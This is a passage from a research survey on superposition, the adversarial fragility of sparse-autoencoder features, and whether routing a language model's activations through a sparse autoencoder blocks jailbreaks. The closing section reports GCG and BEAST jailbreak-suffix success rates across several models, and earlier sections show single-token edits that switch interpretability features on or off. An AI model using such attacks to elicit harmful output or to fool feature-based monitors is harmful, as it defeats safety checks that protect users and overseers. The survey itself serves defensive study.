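Nobody knows the full set of features in a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of four ResNet18 classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, one in the ordinary way and three against L2 perturbations of up to 1, 3 or 5. They then compared how well the autoencoders reconstructed each network's activations with 8, 16 or 32 active latents. The more robust the classifier, the lower the reconstruction error. Gorton and Lewis infer that robust classifiers have less superposition, since a network with fewer features should be easier to describe with a few latents. They write that they have no other hypothesis for the lower error.

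One possible explanation is that adversarial training tends to produce a smoother code. Kong and colleagues found higher exponents in adversarially trained networks, which means that the first few principal components hold more of the variance. A code of fixed size can reconstruct such activations better even if they contain no sparse features. Gorton and Lewis standardised the activations with each network's own mean and standard deviation, but this does not remove the correlations between units that concentrate the variance in those components.

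One way to check this is to train the same autoencoders on random Gaussian data with the same correlations as each network's activations. If the data matched to the robust networks were also easier to reconstruct, we could conclude little about superposition from the original result. Until someone runs this control, the ResNet18 result is weak evidence.

Gorton and Lewis also counted the active latents for clean and attacked images. In the last stage of the network, the average rose from 126 to 351 under PGD, but only to 128 under a single-step attack. The rise under PGD would be expected if attacks activate many interfering features. But an autoencoder trained on clean images may need more latents for any unfamiliar input, so the count for random noise of the same size would be a useful comparison.

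### Predicting attacks from overlaps

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied a task where the correct answer is always known. The input lists evidence for several classes, and the answer is the class with the most evidence. A linear network compresses the list into fewer dimensions and computes a score for each class. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct answer.

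For example, suppose the network writes and reads classes 1, 2 and 3 along the three directions used earlier, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8).

| Evidence for classes 1, 2 and 3 | Score for class 1 | Score for class 2 | Score for class 3 | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1.0, 0.8 | 0.48 | 1.64 | 1.60 | Class 2 |
| 0.1, 1.0, 0.8 | 0.58 | 1.64 | 1.66 | Class 3 |

The correct answer is class 2 in both rows. Adding a little evidence for class 1 makes the network choose class 3, because the directions for classes 1 and 3 overlap. Without overlap, evidence for class 1 could not affect the choice between classes 2 and 3.

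Stevinson and colleagues derived the best perturbation for any such attack. It changes the evidence for each class in proportion to the overlap between that class's direction and wₜ − wₛ, the target class's direction minus the original class's. For the attack in the table, the changes are in the ratio 0.6 to −0.2 to 0.2, so the evidence changes most for class 1, which is neither the original class nor the target.

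They compared this prediction with the perturbations found by PGD, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and averages about 0 for random ones. The similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. These figures mostly confirm that PGD works, because in a linear network the gradient of the difference between two scores is the same for every input and points exactly in the predicted direction. PGD should find that direction whether or not the classes overlap. Attacks that don't use the network's gradients are a harder test, and two of these reached similarities of 0.79 and 0.55 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions.

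When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it didn't need to compress its input, and Stevinson and colleagues found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts at any perturbation size they tried. The network learned orthogonal directions, so each class's score depended only on the evidence for that class. An attacker could change the answer only by changing which class had the most evidence.

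Robustness fell steadily as the number of classes per dimension increased. The table gives percentage accuracy under perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 0.2.

| Classes per dimension | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with 2 dimensions | 98.7 | 75.8 | 31.0 | 11.1 |
| Network with 5 dimensions | 92.0 | 87.2 | 59.0 | 33.5 |

Accuracy is below 100 per cent even with one class per dimension, where there was no compression, perhaps because this measure also counts ordinary mistakes and perturbations that changed the correct answer. Robustness evidently depends on more than the ratio of features to dimensions. The factor √(n/d) is the same for both networks in each column, but with two or more classes per dimension the wider network was more robust, even though it had more classes to tell apart.

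The same theory offers an explanation for why attacks transfer between networks. If one network's directions are a rotated copy of another's, all the overlaps are the same, and so is the best perturbation. Stevinson and colleagues varied how similar the networks became by changing which classes tended to have evidence at the same time. When the classes were independent, each training run arranged the directions differently, and only 5 per cent of attacks transferred. When they paired the classes, 33 per cent transferred. When they arranged the classes in a ring, so that neighbours often had evidence at the same time, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements and 98 per cent of attacks transferred.

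### Vision transformers with a bottleneck

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small patches, on standard sets of photographs. They inserted a narrow layer, or bottleneck, just before the final class scores. For each successful attack, they used the overlaps between class directions to predict how the perturbation would change the scores of classes other than the original and the target. For example, an attack that made the model classify a truck as a car also raised the score for ship and lowered the score for horse.

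On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation between predicted and measured pushes was 0.89 with a two-dimensional bottleneck. It fell to 0.81 with three dimensions, 0.59 with five and 0.16 with ten. On CIFAR-100 it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100.

These correlations show that the overlaps shape an attack's side effects, not that they make the attack easier. With a two-dimensional bottleneck, all ten scores depend on two numbers, so any perturbation that moves an image from one class towards another also moves the remaining scores, in a pattern set largely by the class directions.

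Overlap in this layer seems to have made little difference to vulnerability. When each pixel could change by up to 2 of the 255 brightness levels, accuracy was 11.5 per cent with the two-dimensional bottleneck and 13.8 per cent with ten dimensions, where the average overlap was only 0.12. On clean images, accuracy was 57.6 and 89.1 per cent respectively. Of the images that each network classified correctly when clean, about 20 per cent were still classified correctly under attack with the narrow bottleneck and 15 per cent with the wide one. Accuracy under attack was low at every width, whereas accuracy on blurred or noisy images fell along with clean accuracy. Stevinson and colleagues cite this as evidence that vulnerability isn't just a result of reduced capacity. That is reasonable, but the low accuracy at every width also counts against superposition in the final layer as the main cause.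 Earlier layers may have had more superposition, and this experiment did not change them.

They also trained transformers without a bottleneck and varied weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. Stronger weight decay reduced the number of dimensions the activations effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. This is another reason to be careful with sparse autoencoder loss. Activations that use few dimensions are easy to reconstruct but leave less room for features, so a low loss could accompany more interference.

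Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. The linear classifier discussed earlier, for example, computes a single score, so it has no features to interfere with one another, yet small changes to many pixels still add up to a large change in that score. Stevinson and colleagues expect superposition to matter most when a network has little capacity for its task and to be secondary in other cases.

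### How common superposition is in real networks

Stevinson and colleagues consider superposition normal in large networks. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet computes 1,000 class scores from 512 dimensions, and the language model Llama 3 8B computes scores for more than 128,000 possible next tokens from 4,096. If the directions were evenly spread, √(n/d) would be about 1.4 for the classifier and 5.6 for the language model. A factor of 1.4 is too small to explain much of an ordinary classifier's fragility. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 has only ten classes for its 512 dimensions, so their directions need not overlap, but attacks still reduce its accuracy to almost zero. If superposition causes this fragility, it must occur in the earlier layers.

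Several publications in late 2026 question how much superposition those layers contain. Researchers had used superposition to explain neurons that respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was a mistake. Cammarata had helped find the original example, in which an image classifier called InceptionV1 seemed to spread a car feature across unrelated dog neurons. According to the essay, no later neuron reads that combination back out, so it was not a hidden feature.

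Cammarata blames the confusing neurons in InceptionV1's later layers on problems with its architecture, made worse by weak interpretability tools. In a version with a changed architecture but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, which count each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, suggest that about 90 per cent of its neurons have one main job and another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the figures depend on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one job. The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), presents neurons as sparse, predictable units that researchers can describe concisely.

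*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, examined both what activates a language model's neurons and what those neurons add to its output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" in two unrelated contexts: a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel and a passage about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

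These findings weaken the case for superposition among the neurons in a transformer's feedforward blocks (MLPs), but features may still overlap elsewhere in the model. Shone and Dunlap explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) that each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream, the shared set of activations that successive layers read and update. The vision transformers that Stevinson and colleagues attacked have 12 layers of 1,536 such neurons but a residual stream of only 384 dimensions, so the 18,432 vectors can't all be orthogonal, even if each neuron has a clear function. Some may overlap because they represent related things, so the number of vectors doesn't reveal how many distinct features share the stream.

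Linsefors (2026, *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. This view fits both sets of findings. If it is right, an attacker could still exploit overlaps between features in the stream, but the neurons' thresholds would filter out some of the interference.

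The amount of interference also depends on how many neurons are active together. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep for each token to limit the rise in prediction loss to 2.9 per cent. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. These counts are high for an argument that relies on features rarely being active together, although larger models also have wider residual streams. The counts don't test Cammarata's estimate that 90 per cent of neurons have one main job.

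Features may also not be directions at all. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a vector that steers a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt also found pairs of vectors that each steer the model towards one task when added alone, but towards an unrelated task when added together. The derivation of √(n/d) assumes that a feature's read-out grows in proportion to its strength and that the effects of several features add up. Where a network behaves as Hewitt describes, the number of features per dimension may be a poor predictor of its vulnerability.

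Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 could provide a more direct test if its neurons are free of superposition. Researchers could attack both it and the original, which has the same size and training data. If the retrained version were just as easy to fool, superposition among neurons could not be the main cause of the original's vulnerability.

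## Whether sparse autoencoder features are stable under small changes of text

If a transformer's residual stream holds more features than it has dimensions, reading one feature requires separating it from the others. Interpretability researchers usually try to do this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They label each latent, or unit of the SAE's code, with the concept that seems to activate it. A label is useful only if the latent responds similarly to texts that mean the same thing.

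### How a sparse autoencoder encodes an activation

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the residual stream at a given layer is a list of numbers h, with 2,304 entries in the language model Gemma 2 2B. The SAE turns h into a code z and then back into an approximation ĥ:

z = φ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The code has thousands of latents, sometimes a million, and the columns of W_dec are the atoms. In the basic version, training adjusts the weights W and biases b to minimise

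‖h − ĥ‖₂² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

averaged over many activations. This is almost the objective E, but the SAE learns one encoder for all inputs instead of minimising E afresh for each.

*LangFIR* (2026), which uses SAEs to steer which language a model writes in, defines three common choices for the function φ: ReLU; the top-k rule, as in k-winners-take-all; and JumpReLU, which keeps values above a learned threshold and sets the rest to zero. The top-k rule controls sparsity without a penalty term.

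The table applies these rules to the three atoms used earlier, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), using them as encoder weights. The first activation is d₃ and the second is 0.5d₁.

| | Code for (0.6, 0.8) | Code for (0.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, bias −0.1 | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.4, 0, 0.2 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.85 | 0, 0, 1.0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.5, 0, 0.3 |
| Matching pursuit, at most 2 atoms | 0, 0, 1.0 | 0.5, 0, 0 |
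| Sparse inference, λ = 0.1 | 0, 0, 0.9 | 0.4, 0, 0 |

Only the last two methods find the right atom both times. No threshold would work for d₁, because its inner product is 0.6 when only d₃ is present and 0.5 when d₁ is present. A trained encoder can use weights other than the atoms themselves, and could detect d₁ with the weights (0.8, −0.6), which give zero for d₃. But d₂ would lower the result, so d₁ at 0.5 would go undetected whenever d₂ was present at 1.

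Matching pursuit succeeds because it selects atoms one at a time. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that it selects the atom that best matches the input, subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats the search on what remains, whereas the top-k rule chooses all its latents at once. Here nothing remains after d₃'s contribution is subtracted, so matching pursuit stops.

The value of a ReLU or JumpReLU latent depends only on the inner product of h with one row of W_enc, so its iso-response surfaces in activation space are flat. Under the top-k rule, a latent keeps its full value while it is among the k largest and is zero otherwise, so its surfaces are flat pieces that end abruptly. Units in an LCA gradually reduce each other's values, but latents under the top-k rule can only push each other out of the k largest.

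Paiton and colleagues' argument relies on that gradual inhibition, so it does not transfer directly to SAEs. This is an inference from the equations, since nobody appears to have measured response surfaces for the latents of a language model's SAE. Paiton's comparison of attacks on an LCA and a sparse autoencoder comes closest, but it used images. The flatness also concerns changes to h, whereas editing a text changes h only through the nonlinear layers below.

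### What one-pass encoding loses

A one-pass encoder is exact when the atoms are orthogonal and, according to *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), in a few looser cases if the encoder and decoder have separate weights. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* extends O'Neill and colleagues' proof of the limits of one-pass encoders to noisy data in which each feature is either present or absent. If a feature's atom overlaps with another but isn't parallel to it, an encoder can't compute the exact probability that the feature is present by projecting the input onto one direction and applying a function to the result. The proof covers ReLU and JumpReLU encoders but not top-k encoders, in which each latent's output depends on all the others, so it leaves open whether top-k encoders can compute the probability exactly.

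It is less clear how much this matters in practice. In synthetic data with 16 sources and 8 measurements, O'Neill and colleagues found that the codes from sparse coding matched the true ones over 10 per cent better than an SAE's did. On activations from GPT-2, though, an LCA's latents were no easier to interpret than an SAE's. Both had a median score of about 0.6 on an automated test of how well a latent's description predicts where it will be active, while an encoder with one extra hidden layer scored 0.83. O'Neill and colleagues think they trained the LCA poorly, so the comparison may underrate it.

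*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* introduces a method that lets latents compete over repeated steps. With 524,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B, the best single latent for each of 113 classification tasks averaged 78.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 77.4 per cent for the best one-pass encoder trained on the same amount of text. The method also learns its dictionary differently, so competition may not explain all of the improvement. According to the paper's review of other attempts, matching pursuit encoders reconstructed Gemma's activations better than one-pass encoders but did worse on such classification tasks.

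The dictionary may be a bigger problem than the encoder. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on synthetic data in which only certain combinations of features occurred together. The SAEs recovered the features poorly when tested on new combinations. Replacing the encoder with full sparse inference on the same dictionary did not solve the problem, because the dictionary's learned directions were substantially wrong. Sparse inference with the true dictionary recovered the features almost perfectly. An out-of-place word in an ordinary sentence may also produce a combination of features that was rare in the SAE's training data. If so, a better encoder alone would not make the code reliable.

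### Changing one token

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much an SAE's code changes when a single token changes. They tested JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and 9B and a top-k SAE on Llama 3 8B, with about 16,000 to 131,000 latents per SAE.

The texts came from four datasets, each with two contrasting kinds: harmful and harmless instructions, business and sports headlines, positive and negative phrases from film reviews, and sentences about art and science. Most were 5 to 30 tokens long. For each model, SAE and dataset, Li and colleagues chose 200 pairs of unrelated texts, with one text of each kind in every pair. They added the words "The previous sentence is about" to the end of every text and read the code there, so that the code would reflect what the text was about.

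They measured the overlap between two codes as the share of the k most active latents that the codes have in common, where k is the number of latents active for the second text. In each trial they replaced one token of the first text or added one at the end. The results are averages over all positions, so an attacker who could pick the best position would do at least as well.

The main results are for Gemma 2 9B with 131,000 latents and the dataset of instructions, and Li and colleagues report similar trends elsewhere. When they chose the replacement token to disrupt the code, overlap with the original fell from 100 per cent to roughly 20 to 30 per cent. In the headline "Office Depot Sees Profit Below Views", replacing "Depot" with "UITableView", a term from iPhone programming, reduced it to 23.8 per cent. When they chose the token to make the code resemble that of the other text in the pair,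 overlap with that text nearly doubled. "Federated sales decline in August" shared 27.1 per cent of its top latents with a headline about the runner El Guerrouj, and 61.3 per cent after they changed "sales" to "defenses".

The researchers also tried to switch five chosen latents on or off for each text. Overall, they succeeded with more than 60 per cent of the chosen latents, and they switched off about 90 per cent of those that were active. The only consistent failures were in switching on the latents with the lowest values for a text, probably because many of these never respond to anything.

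Changing one token could disrupt the SAE's code because the SAE is fragile or because the language model's activations have changed. To separate these explanations, Li and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict one property directly from the model's activations. Each probe detected one of the two kinds of text in a dataset, such as harmful instructions, with at least 90 per cent accuracy on the original texts. On the changed texts, the share of cases the probes missed rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and it did not rise in four of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. They conclude that the attacks do not substantially alter the model's internal representations.

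That conclusion is stronger than the probe results support. A probe measures one broad property along one direction, such as whether a headline is about business, and the activations could change a lot in other directions without affecting it. The comparison is also uneven, because it compares one property of the activations with the whole list of active latents. A fairer test would train the same probe on the SAE's code. If that probe also kept working, the code would have preserved the broad meaning despite the low overlap.

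### Whether overlap exaggerates the instability

Li and colleagues also tested changes not designed to do damage, using the language model GPT-4.1-mini to write 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. Average overlap with the original ranged from 66.2 per cent (Llama 3 8B) to 73.4 per cent (Gemma 2 2B with the narrower SAE). In both Gemma models, the wider SAE had the lower overlap. Yet the synonyms did not switch any of the chosen latents on or off.

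These two results are consistent if the synonyms mostly affected weakly active latents. For the switching-off test, Li and colleagues chose the latents with the highest values, and all of them stayed on. The roughly 30 per cent that dropped out of the top k must therefore have come from lower in the ranking.

Overlap counts every latent equally, however weak it is. If the five active latents in a code have values of 5, 4, 1, 0.9 and 0.8, and a synonym replaces the last three with others of the same strength, overlap falls to 40 per cent but the cosine similarity between the two codes is still 0.94. Latents near the cutoff can also switch on or off for trivial reasons. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a trained encoder and a simple form of matching pursuit shared only about 82 per cent of their active latents for the same activations, though their relative reconstruction errors differed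 by just 0.024.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured this effect of the cutoff. They trained top-k SAEs on GPT-2 and checked whether latents that were active for a text stayed active for a paraphrase of it. Of the latents closest to the cutoff, 94.1 per cent dropped out, compared with 0.6 per cent of those farthest from it. In one case, a latent ranked 128th, the last rank that counts as active, fell to 155th after a paraphrase that kept the sentence's content.

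Rare latents were the least stable. With 12,288 latents and k = 128, those active on 0.5 to 5 per cent of activations stayed active in 58.5 per cent of paraphrases, compared with 95.6 per cent for those active on at least half. Part of this difference is unavoidable, since a latent that is active for most texts will usually be active for any paraphrase. Huang and colleagues also averaged the activations over each text before encoding them, although the SAEs were trained on activations from single tokens, so the rates for single tokens may differ.

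Raising k from 32 to 128 reduced the survival of rare latents from 64.5 to 49.7 per cent, averaged over three dictionary widths, even though it improved reconstruction. The width made little difference. Huang and colleagues then added a term to the training objective. It penalises the SAE when a latent that is active for a text does not, on a paraphrase of that text, score far enough above the latents just below the cutoff. On new texts, survival in GPT-2 rose from 46.7 to 55.5 per cent with almost no loss in reconstruction. The method helped slightly in a Qwen model and not at all in Gemma 2 9B.

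The cutoff can explain much of the synonym result, but it explains the deliberate attacks less well, because Li and colleagues switched off latents that were far above it. In the headline "Colgate to cut workforce", replacing "to" with "mycelium" moved one latent from 4th place to 1,247th. By this measure, one badly chosen token also makes a text look about as different from its original as an unrelated text does. The overlap after an attack is 20 to 30 per cent, and the unrelated pairs that Li and colleagues selected shared less than 30 per cent of their top latents (35 per cent for Gemma 2 2B). Some of the overlap may come from the identical words at the end of every text.

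### Whether one token is a small change

Li and colleagues measure the size of a change by edit distance, the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. They assume that if two texts are d edits apart, the distance between their meanings is at least L₁d and at most L₂d, for some positive constants L₁ and L₂.

Neither half of this assumption is convincing. Replacing "good" with "great" in a film review takes one edit, and so does replacing it with "bad". L₂ must be large enough to allow for the second change, so the upper limit doesn't guarantee that one edit changes the meaning only slightly. The lower limit fails for paraphrases, which can change every word and keep the meaning. Even the synonym test relies on an edit that barely changes the meaning, so L₁ would have to be close to zero.

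Changes in SAE latents are hardest to interpret in short texts, where one token can be a fifth of a headline. A good SAE should respond when "UITableView" appears in a story about office supplies, and some of the newly active latents may correctly represent programming. Similarly, "Federated defenses decline" could well be about sport, so latents for sport may also be correct. These substitutions are obvious to any reader, whereas adversarial changes to images usually leave the picture looking the same.

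In the strongest examples, the word that activates a latent does not change. Li and colleagues took a latent labelled on the website Neuronpedia that responds to verbs such as "hurled", "fled" and "fell". In a sentence where a man "hurled" a radio, they switched the latent off at "hurled" by changing the earlier word "several" to "Mesozoic". This made the sentence odd but didn't change the verb's meaning. Such examples are better evidence of a fault than low overlap is, though they are a few illustrations rather than a measured rate.

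Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, compared texts by content rather than by edit distance. They showed a language model several passages that activate a latent, had it write new passages with the same property, and counted how often the latent activated on the new passages. They tested 2,061 latents from a million-latent SAE on Gemma 2 2B.

Most of the latents activated reliably. Of 1,347 that an automated test rated as highly interpretable, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer. Human judges, who did not know each passage's source, rated 79 per cent of the passages that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its usual ones. They gave the same rating to 83 per cent of the genuine passages, so poor writing does not explain the failures.

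About 6 per cent of interpretable latents were therefore unreliable by this standard, a far less alarming result than those for deliberately chosen tokens. The figure may be too low, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare latents and those that often failed to respond to shortened versions of their own examples. They found that wider SAEs had lower average sensitivity, whereas Huang and colleagues found that width made little difference once k was fixed. The two studies used different kinds of SAE, and Huang and colleagues' widest dictionary in that comparison had 12,288 latents.

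### Feature absorption

Tian and colleagues describe feature absorption as a special case of poor sensitivity with a known cause. In absorption, a latent for a general concept, such as mathematics, stays off when a latent for a more specific one, such as algebra, is active. Someone reading the sparse code would wrongly conclude that a text about algebra is not about mathematics.

The penalty on activity encourages this. Suppose a model represents mathematics and algebra along two orthogonal directions of length one, m and g, and a text about algebra activates both at 1. An SAE with one latent for each direction has a total activity of 2. If the algebra latent's atom is instead (m + g)/√2, that latent alone can reconstruct the activation with a value of √2, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is equally good and the code is sparser, so training favours the second solution if algebra always comes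 with mathematics.

The mathematics latent then has to stay off for algebra. Its encoder can do this by taking the dot product of the activation with m − g, which is 1 for mathematics in general and 0 for algebra. Replacing "mathematics" with "algebra" in a sentence could therefore switch the latent off, even though the sentence is still about mathematics.

Full sparse inference would not prevent absorption with this dictionary. The mathematics atom overlaps with the combined atom by 0.71, and 0.71 × 1.41 is 1, which is enough to cancel all support for the mathematics latent. Explaining away, which is supposed to make sparse codes robust, removes a correct label here. A proof sketch in *sparsity is the enemy of feature extraction ft absorption* also attributes the problem to the sparsity objective.

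*The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders* instead attributes absorption and several other faults to the shared encoder. It reports that they became less severe when the code was optimised partly or wholly for each input, but also that greater sparsity usually made several such faults worse. The encoder may well contribute, but in the example above the objective alone is enough to cause absorption.

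### Training on masked text

Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, tried to reduce absorption by changing the training text. They gave each token a 0.3 probability of being replaced by "..." before the language model read it, then trained the SAE on the resulting activations. They aimed to break up patterns of words that usually occur together, so that the SAE would be less likely to merge a general concept with a specific one.

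They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on Pythia-160M, a small language model, and on Gemma 2 2B. The table gives the SAEs' absorption scores (higher is better).

| Active latents (L0) | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, ordinary training | 86.1 | 91.6 | 94.7 | 97.4 |
| Pythia-160M, masked training | 88.5 | 93.5 | 96.4 | 98.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ordinary training | 90.8 | 97.4 | 99.0 | 99.2 |
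| Gemma 2 2B, masked training | 94.6 | 98.8 | 97.3 | 99.0 |

Masking helped most when few latents were active. Assuming a score of 100 means no absorption, masking with 20 active latents removed about a sixth of the absorption in Pythia and two-fifths in Gemma. In Gemma, masking made the score slightly worse at 80 and 160 active latents, where there was little absorption to remove.

At 20 active latents, the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reconstructed fell only slightly, from 72.2 to 71.3 per cent in Pythia and from 53.5 to 53.1 per cent in Gemma. Masking half the tokens in Pythia raised the absorption score further, to 89.6, but lowered the reconstructed variance to 69.5 per cent.

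Narayanaswamy and colleagues also trained classifiers on the latents and tested them on eight datasets that differed from the training data. Masking improved the average score by 1.5 points for Pythia and 2.4 for Gemma, though classifiers trained on the models' raw activations still did better. These gains are modest, and the published tables don't report how much scores varied between training runs. On ordinary classification tasks, masking changed Gemma's scores by −0.3, +4.0, −0.4 and −0.3 points at the four sparsity levels, so a gain at a single level may be due to chance.

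In that paper, "robustness" means handling unfamiliar data, not resisting adversarially chosen changes. Nobody seems to have repeated Li and colleagues' tests on SAEs trained with masking. The synonym test would be especially useful, because masking trains the SAE to handle altered context but provides no information about which texts mean the same thing.

Changing the number of active latents (k) is unlikely to solve both absorption and instability under paraphrase. Increasing k from 20 to 160 improved Pythia's absorption score from 86.1 to 97.4 without any masking. But when Huang and colleagues increased k, more latents ended up close to the cutoff, and rare ones stayed active in fewer paraphrases. If both results hold within a single model, a higher k makes general concepts less likely to be absorbed into specific ones, but makes rare concepts more likely to be lost when someone rewords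 the text.

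## Whether passing activations through a sparse autoencoder protects a language model

Researchers normally use an SAE only to inspect a language model. Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) inserted one into the model's computation to test whether it protects against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. At one layer, they replaced the residual stream h with the SAE's reconstruction ĥ, so later layers received only the information preserved in the sparse code. They left the model's weights unchanged and let gradients pass through the SAE.

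### Attacks on six models

Saiyed and colleagues tested Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion, and Mistral 7B, all with existing sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They used two automated white-box attacks, GCG, which uses the model's gradients, and BEAST, which does not, to produce suffixes for about 218 harmful requests. They ran each attack separately against the unaltered model and the version with the SAE. With the SAE, the median success rate across the six models fell from 55.0 to 19.05 per cent for GCG, and from 19.35 to 9.7 per cent for BEAST.

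The table shows GCG's success rate (%) on each model next to the rate for the same requests without a suffix. The medians of these rates, 53.2 and 20.0, differ slightly from the headline figures.

| | Unaltered: no suffix | Unaltered: GCG | With SAE: no suffix | With SAE: suffix made for unaltered model | With SAE: suffix made for SAE version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 13.8 | 53.2 | 8.3 | 7.1 | 23.9 |
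| Gemma 2 9B | 29.6 | 77.3 | 1.8 | 9.2 | 38.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 52.8 | 74.8 | 33.5 | 38.5 | 41.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8 | 49.5 | 26.1 | 22.5 | 14.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.6 | 43.1 | 10.1 | 18.1 | 5.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.6 | 53.2 | 16.1 | 9.6 | 16.1 |

On the Gemma models, the suffixes made for the SAE version worked best against it, as expected. On both Llama models, they worked less well than using no suffix, which means the attack failed and the figures of 14.2 and 5.5 per cent overstate the protection. If the attacker uses whichever of the three options works best on each model, the median success rate with the SAE is 25.0 per cent. That is still less than half the rate for the unaltered models, though a better attack could raise it.

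The BEAST results are much weaker evidence that the defence is effective, because the attack barely worked on the undefended models. On four of the six unaltered models, BEAST's suffixes succeeded less often than the request alone, and the median success rate for requests alone was 25.6 per cent.

### Sparsity and depth

Saiyed and colleagues next varied the sparsity of the SAE at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and tested each setting with suffixes made for the unaltered model. With an average of 11 active latents (L0), 0.9 per cent of these transferred attacks succeeded, or about 2 requests in 218. The rate rose to 3.2 per cent with 36 active latents, 14.4 per cent with 68, 15.6 per cent with 138 and 21.2 per cent with 310.

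This is a clear trend, but only for transferred attacks. In the main experiment on the same model, transferred suffixes succeeded 9.2 per cent of the time, while suffixes made for the SAE version succeeded 38.1 per cent of the time. The trend may therefore reflect only how easily a sparser SAE disrupts a suffix made for a different model, rather than how hard the SAE version is to attack directly.

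In Llama 3.1 8B, sparsity made less difference than the choice of SAE. Transferred attacks succeeded 0.5 per cent of the time with 32 or 64 active latents and 2.3 per cent with 128 or 256. They succeeded 22.5 per cent of the time in the main experiment, which used a different SAE at the same layer.

Inserting the SAE in a late layer gave little protection. In Gemma 2 9B, transferred attacks succeeded 0.9 per cent of the time with the SAE at layer 5, 13.9 per cent at layer 20 and 51.4 per cent at layer 35. In Qwen2.5 7B, the rate was zero at layer 7 but 59.6 per cent at layer 23, about the same as with no SAE. Saiyed and colleagues recommend intermediate layers because inserting the SAE in early ones can disturb the model's behaviour. With the SAE at layer 5, Gemma complied with 12.2 per cent of harmful requests that had no suffix, so adding the transferred suffixes made it less compliant.

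### A bottleneck or a harder search?

Saiyed and colleagues suggest that the SAE acts as a "representational bottleneck", because passing activations through a sparse code leaves an attacker fewer useful directions in which to perturb them. Neither of the two pieces of evidence they offer is strong.

Successful adversarial suffixes seem to rely on the same latents, but two texts of the same type apparently share about a third of their latents whether or not they are adversarial. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of latents active in both texts by the number active in either. The average was 0.36 between adversarial suffixes, 0.33 between random texts, and 0.09 between a suffix and a random text.

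The other concerns the gradients during the GCG search. In both Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the SAE made successive gradients more alike, and the search ended further from its goal. In Llama, the gradients' cosine similarity rose from 0.50 to 0.80, and the effective number of directions they covered fell from 1.88 to 1.72. In Gemma, the number of directions hardly changed (1.85 and 1.84), so only Llama showed the narrowing that a bottleneck should cause.

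The search may also stall for a simpler reason, which is that the SAE makes effective suffixes harder to find without making them rarer. Saiyed and colleagues reject this explanation, known as gradient masking, because the attacker had full access to the gradients. Full access doesn't rule out masking, because it occurred in k-winners-take-all networks even though attackers had full access to their gradients, and the outputs of JumpReLU and top-k SAEs have similar jumps.

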